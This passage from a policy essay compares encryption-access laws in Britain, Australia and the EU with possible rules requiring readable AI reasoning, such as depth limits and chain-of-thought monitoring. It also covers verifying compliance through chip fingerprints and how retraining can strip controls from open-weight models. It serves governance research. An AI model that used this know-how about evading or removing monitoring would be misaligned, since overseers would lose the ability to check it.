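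So far, the dispute has changed the law's practical effect only within Britain. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that on 21 November new British users still could not turn the setting on. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but Apple has not set a deadline. If the reports about the first notice are right, Britain asked for access to data worldwide but has so far obtained a weaker product for its own residents. American pressure probably helped narrow the demand, though the secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

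### Australia's powers

Australia passed its Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. The act applies to almost any company whose electronic service has at least one user in Australia, wherever the company is based. It gives the authorities three powers:

- A **technical assistance request** asks a company to help voluntarily.
- A **technical assistance notice** orders a company to give help that it is already able to give.
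- A **technical capability notice** orders a company to build a new means of helping.

Officials may not use these powers to make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. Critics have complained since the bill appeared that this term is too vague, because a weakness meant for one suspect's phone may work on others. The act also gives a company a defence for failing to comply in another country if complying would have broken that country's law.

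At first, police relied on the voluntary power. Government reports show seven requests by June 2019 and eleven in the following year, with no compulsory notices in either period. In 2024 Mike Burgess, head of the intelligence agency ASIO, warned companies that he might soon start using his compulsory powers.

Despite the low numbers, the law may have influenced companies, which may agree to voluntary requests because they know an order could follow. But the numbers suggest that Australia has not tested how far it can compel a reluctant foreign company. Companies are generally forbidden to reveal what the authorities asked for, so the public cannot judge whether the ban on systemic weaknesses has worked.

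### The European Union's two plans

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse. Opponents call it "Chat Control" because it would have let authorities order services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Negotiators have since provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

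The remaining dispute concerns services that can already read their users' messages. Providers may scan these messages voluntarily under a temporary law that the EU extended in July (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wants scanning to target particular users and require a judge's approval, while the Commission and national governments disagree. At least nine governments want to let providers look for known abuse images, new ones, and adults grooming children, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026).

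The talks should finish on 8 December, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, found important points still open on 2 December. Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. If the talks fail, the temporary law will still apply until April 2028.

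The second plan, a roadmap the Commission published in June 2025, covers police access to data more generally. It promised a study in 2026 of technologies for lawful access to encrypted data, and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. The roadmap itself imposes no duties on companies. Even the EU, with about 450 million people, has so far found it easier to agree on access to data that companies can already read than to encrypted messages.

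### How companies respond to conflicting laws

Apple responded in Britain by removing a feature in that country alone. In China it agreed to let a Chinese company, GCBD, run iCloud for mainland customers and store their data there. Other companies have threatened to leave. BlackBerry announced in 2015 that it would quit Pakistan rather than give the government access to its business customers' messages, but stayed when Pakistan dropped the demand. WhatsApp told an Indian court in 2024 that it would leave if it had to break its encryption. Such threats are more credible when the country is a small part of a company's business.

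Apple could confine the change to Britain because Advanced Data Protection is a setting. Some legibility requirements could also be confined to one country. A developer could offer a readable mode only in the country that required it, or store reasoning traces only for customers there.

A limit on opaque serial depth would be much harder to confine to one country, because it concerns the design of the model. Few developers would train a second frontier model for one market. The rest would have to follow the limit everywhere, sell an older or smaller model in that country, or leave that market. In the 1990s, the cost of making separate versions led companies to apply American export limits to products they sold in the United States. The same cost could lead AI developers to follow one large market's depth limit worldwide.

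### Why frontier developers are easier to find

One programmer wrote the first version of PGP, and anyone with a computer could copy it, but training a frontier AI model takes a lot of expensive equipment. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A run ten times larger would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time, and they would use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes.

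A regulator can find facilities of this size through electricity connections, building permits and satellite images. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. Smugglers have got some chips through, but governments can delay physical shipments, which they could not do with downloads of PGP.

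An inspector who finds a data centre can learn who might be training a powerful model but not how the model reasons, because a looped model and an ordinary one can run on the same chips in the same building. To enforce a depth limit, the inspector would need to see the design or have someone trustworthy verify it.

Thresholds based on training also miss part of a model's ability. *Beyond Training* points out that a developer can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. An ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> training calculations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that does more work on each question. The second model would fall well below the European threshold. The training total also would not show whether the extra work happens in readable text or in loops that nobody can read.

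Research spreads even more easily than software. Geiping's team and Zhu's team both published their looped designs and released the trained models. Zhu's team included researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. An American ban on recurrent depth could stop American companies from selling such models, but the idea would still be public.

### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading American systems. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model. *Beyond Training* concludes that such retraining can remove controls built into a model, although outside controls, such as a cloud company's checks on its customers, may survive. Retraining could also remove a readable mode. It may even change a model's depth. In November 2025, Sean McLeish and colleagues reported that further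 training could turn an ordinary pretrained model into a looped one.

Because of the delay, a national rule could still slow American developers somewhat without putting them behind. Suppose unrestricted foreign models are six months behind, and a readability law sets American developers back four months. The Americans would still be ahead, and most customers would have no reason to switch. If the law set them back eight months, the foreign models would be two months ahead. The size of the monitorability tax therefore matters as much as the number of foreign alternatives, and it could grow after the law passes.

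Open-weight models are harder to control than closed ones but much easier to inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could calculate depth limits for Gemma 3 because its design was public, and Emmons and colleagues could grade the full reasoning of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A European or American regulator could run the same analyses on any Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer or the Chinese government. It would learn less about a closed domestic model if the developer refused to cooperate.

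A government could also enforce a rule through cloud companies, by forbidding those under its jurisdiction to run models that exceed a depth limit, no matter who built them. This would cover most businesses that rent computing power, but not people who run models on their own machines or rent machines in a country without the rule.

### Checking compliance abroad

The kind of international agreement Delaney and colleagues consider would have to let each side check the other's models without learning its trade secrets.

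In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, who also appears earlier as Yo Shavit, proposed a way to check rules on large training runs. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments keep track of who owns the most advanced AI chips.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the developer's record.

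The proposal would require the developer's record to include the model's design, which inspectors could use to calculate opaque serial depth, although the proposal was not about readable reasoning. Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a secret project used 5% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). At 1%, the chance would be 63%. These figures assume that nobody has tampered with the recording and that every chip is on the register, so the sampling would fail if a government hid a data centre.

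An agreement on tested monitorability would require inspectors to run the tests on the model that a developer actually used and confirm that the developer had not substituted a more readable one. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of governing AI systems while they are running, including chain-of-thought monitoring, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty, but it works best when the organisation running the model cooperates.

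This is a serious limit on any treaty, but governments could still agree if each wanted readable reasoning for its own protection. China has an interest in controlling its own AI agents whatever the United States does. When DeepSeek trained R1, it rewarded the model for reasoning in a consistent language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly worsened performance. DeepSeek accepted this small monitorability tax without a treaty, though it did so to please users, not to meet a safety rule.

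No government appears to have made readable reasoning a legal requirement. The closest official Chinese text is probably the 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. It recommends that developers explain a system's reasoning in a way that accurately reflects how it reached its results. That is close to a demand for faithfulness, but the framework sets no test for it and rules out no design. China's binding rules for public AI services deal mainly with models' outputs and training data. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty countries, has discussed chain-of-thought monitoring, but it summarises research and does not set standards.

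### What access to the European market can achieve

Regulators of a large market can make foreign developers follow their rules without a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must appoint an EU representative if they have no office there, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the EU added a readability requirement to these rules, a Californian or Chinese company would have to meet it to serve customers there.

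Companies may keep a product out of a market if they decide its customers are not worth the work of complying with local rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming model that could handle images, because of uncertainty about European rules. A European depth limit would be more likely to spread abroad if developers could meet it easily. If they could not, they would be more likely to withhold new models and leave Europeans with older ones.

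In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then, its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek's R1 model was open-weight, so Italians could still download it from elsewhere and run it themselves.

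Market access also gives a regulator little influence over a model that a foreign developer keeps for its own research. *Beyond Training* notes that the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but officials have barely worked out how to apply it there. A laboratory with no European customers would have little reason to cooperate with them, and a foreign army would have even less. Such a laboratory could use a model with unreadable reasoning to help build its next one, and European officials might not hear of the first model until the second went on sale.
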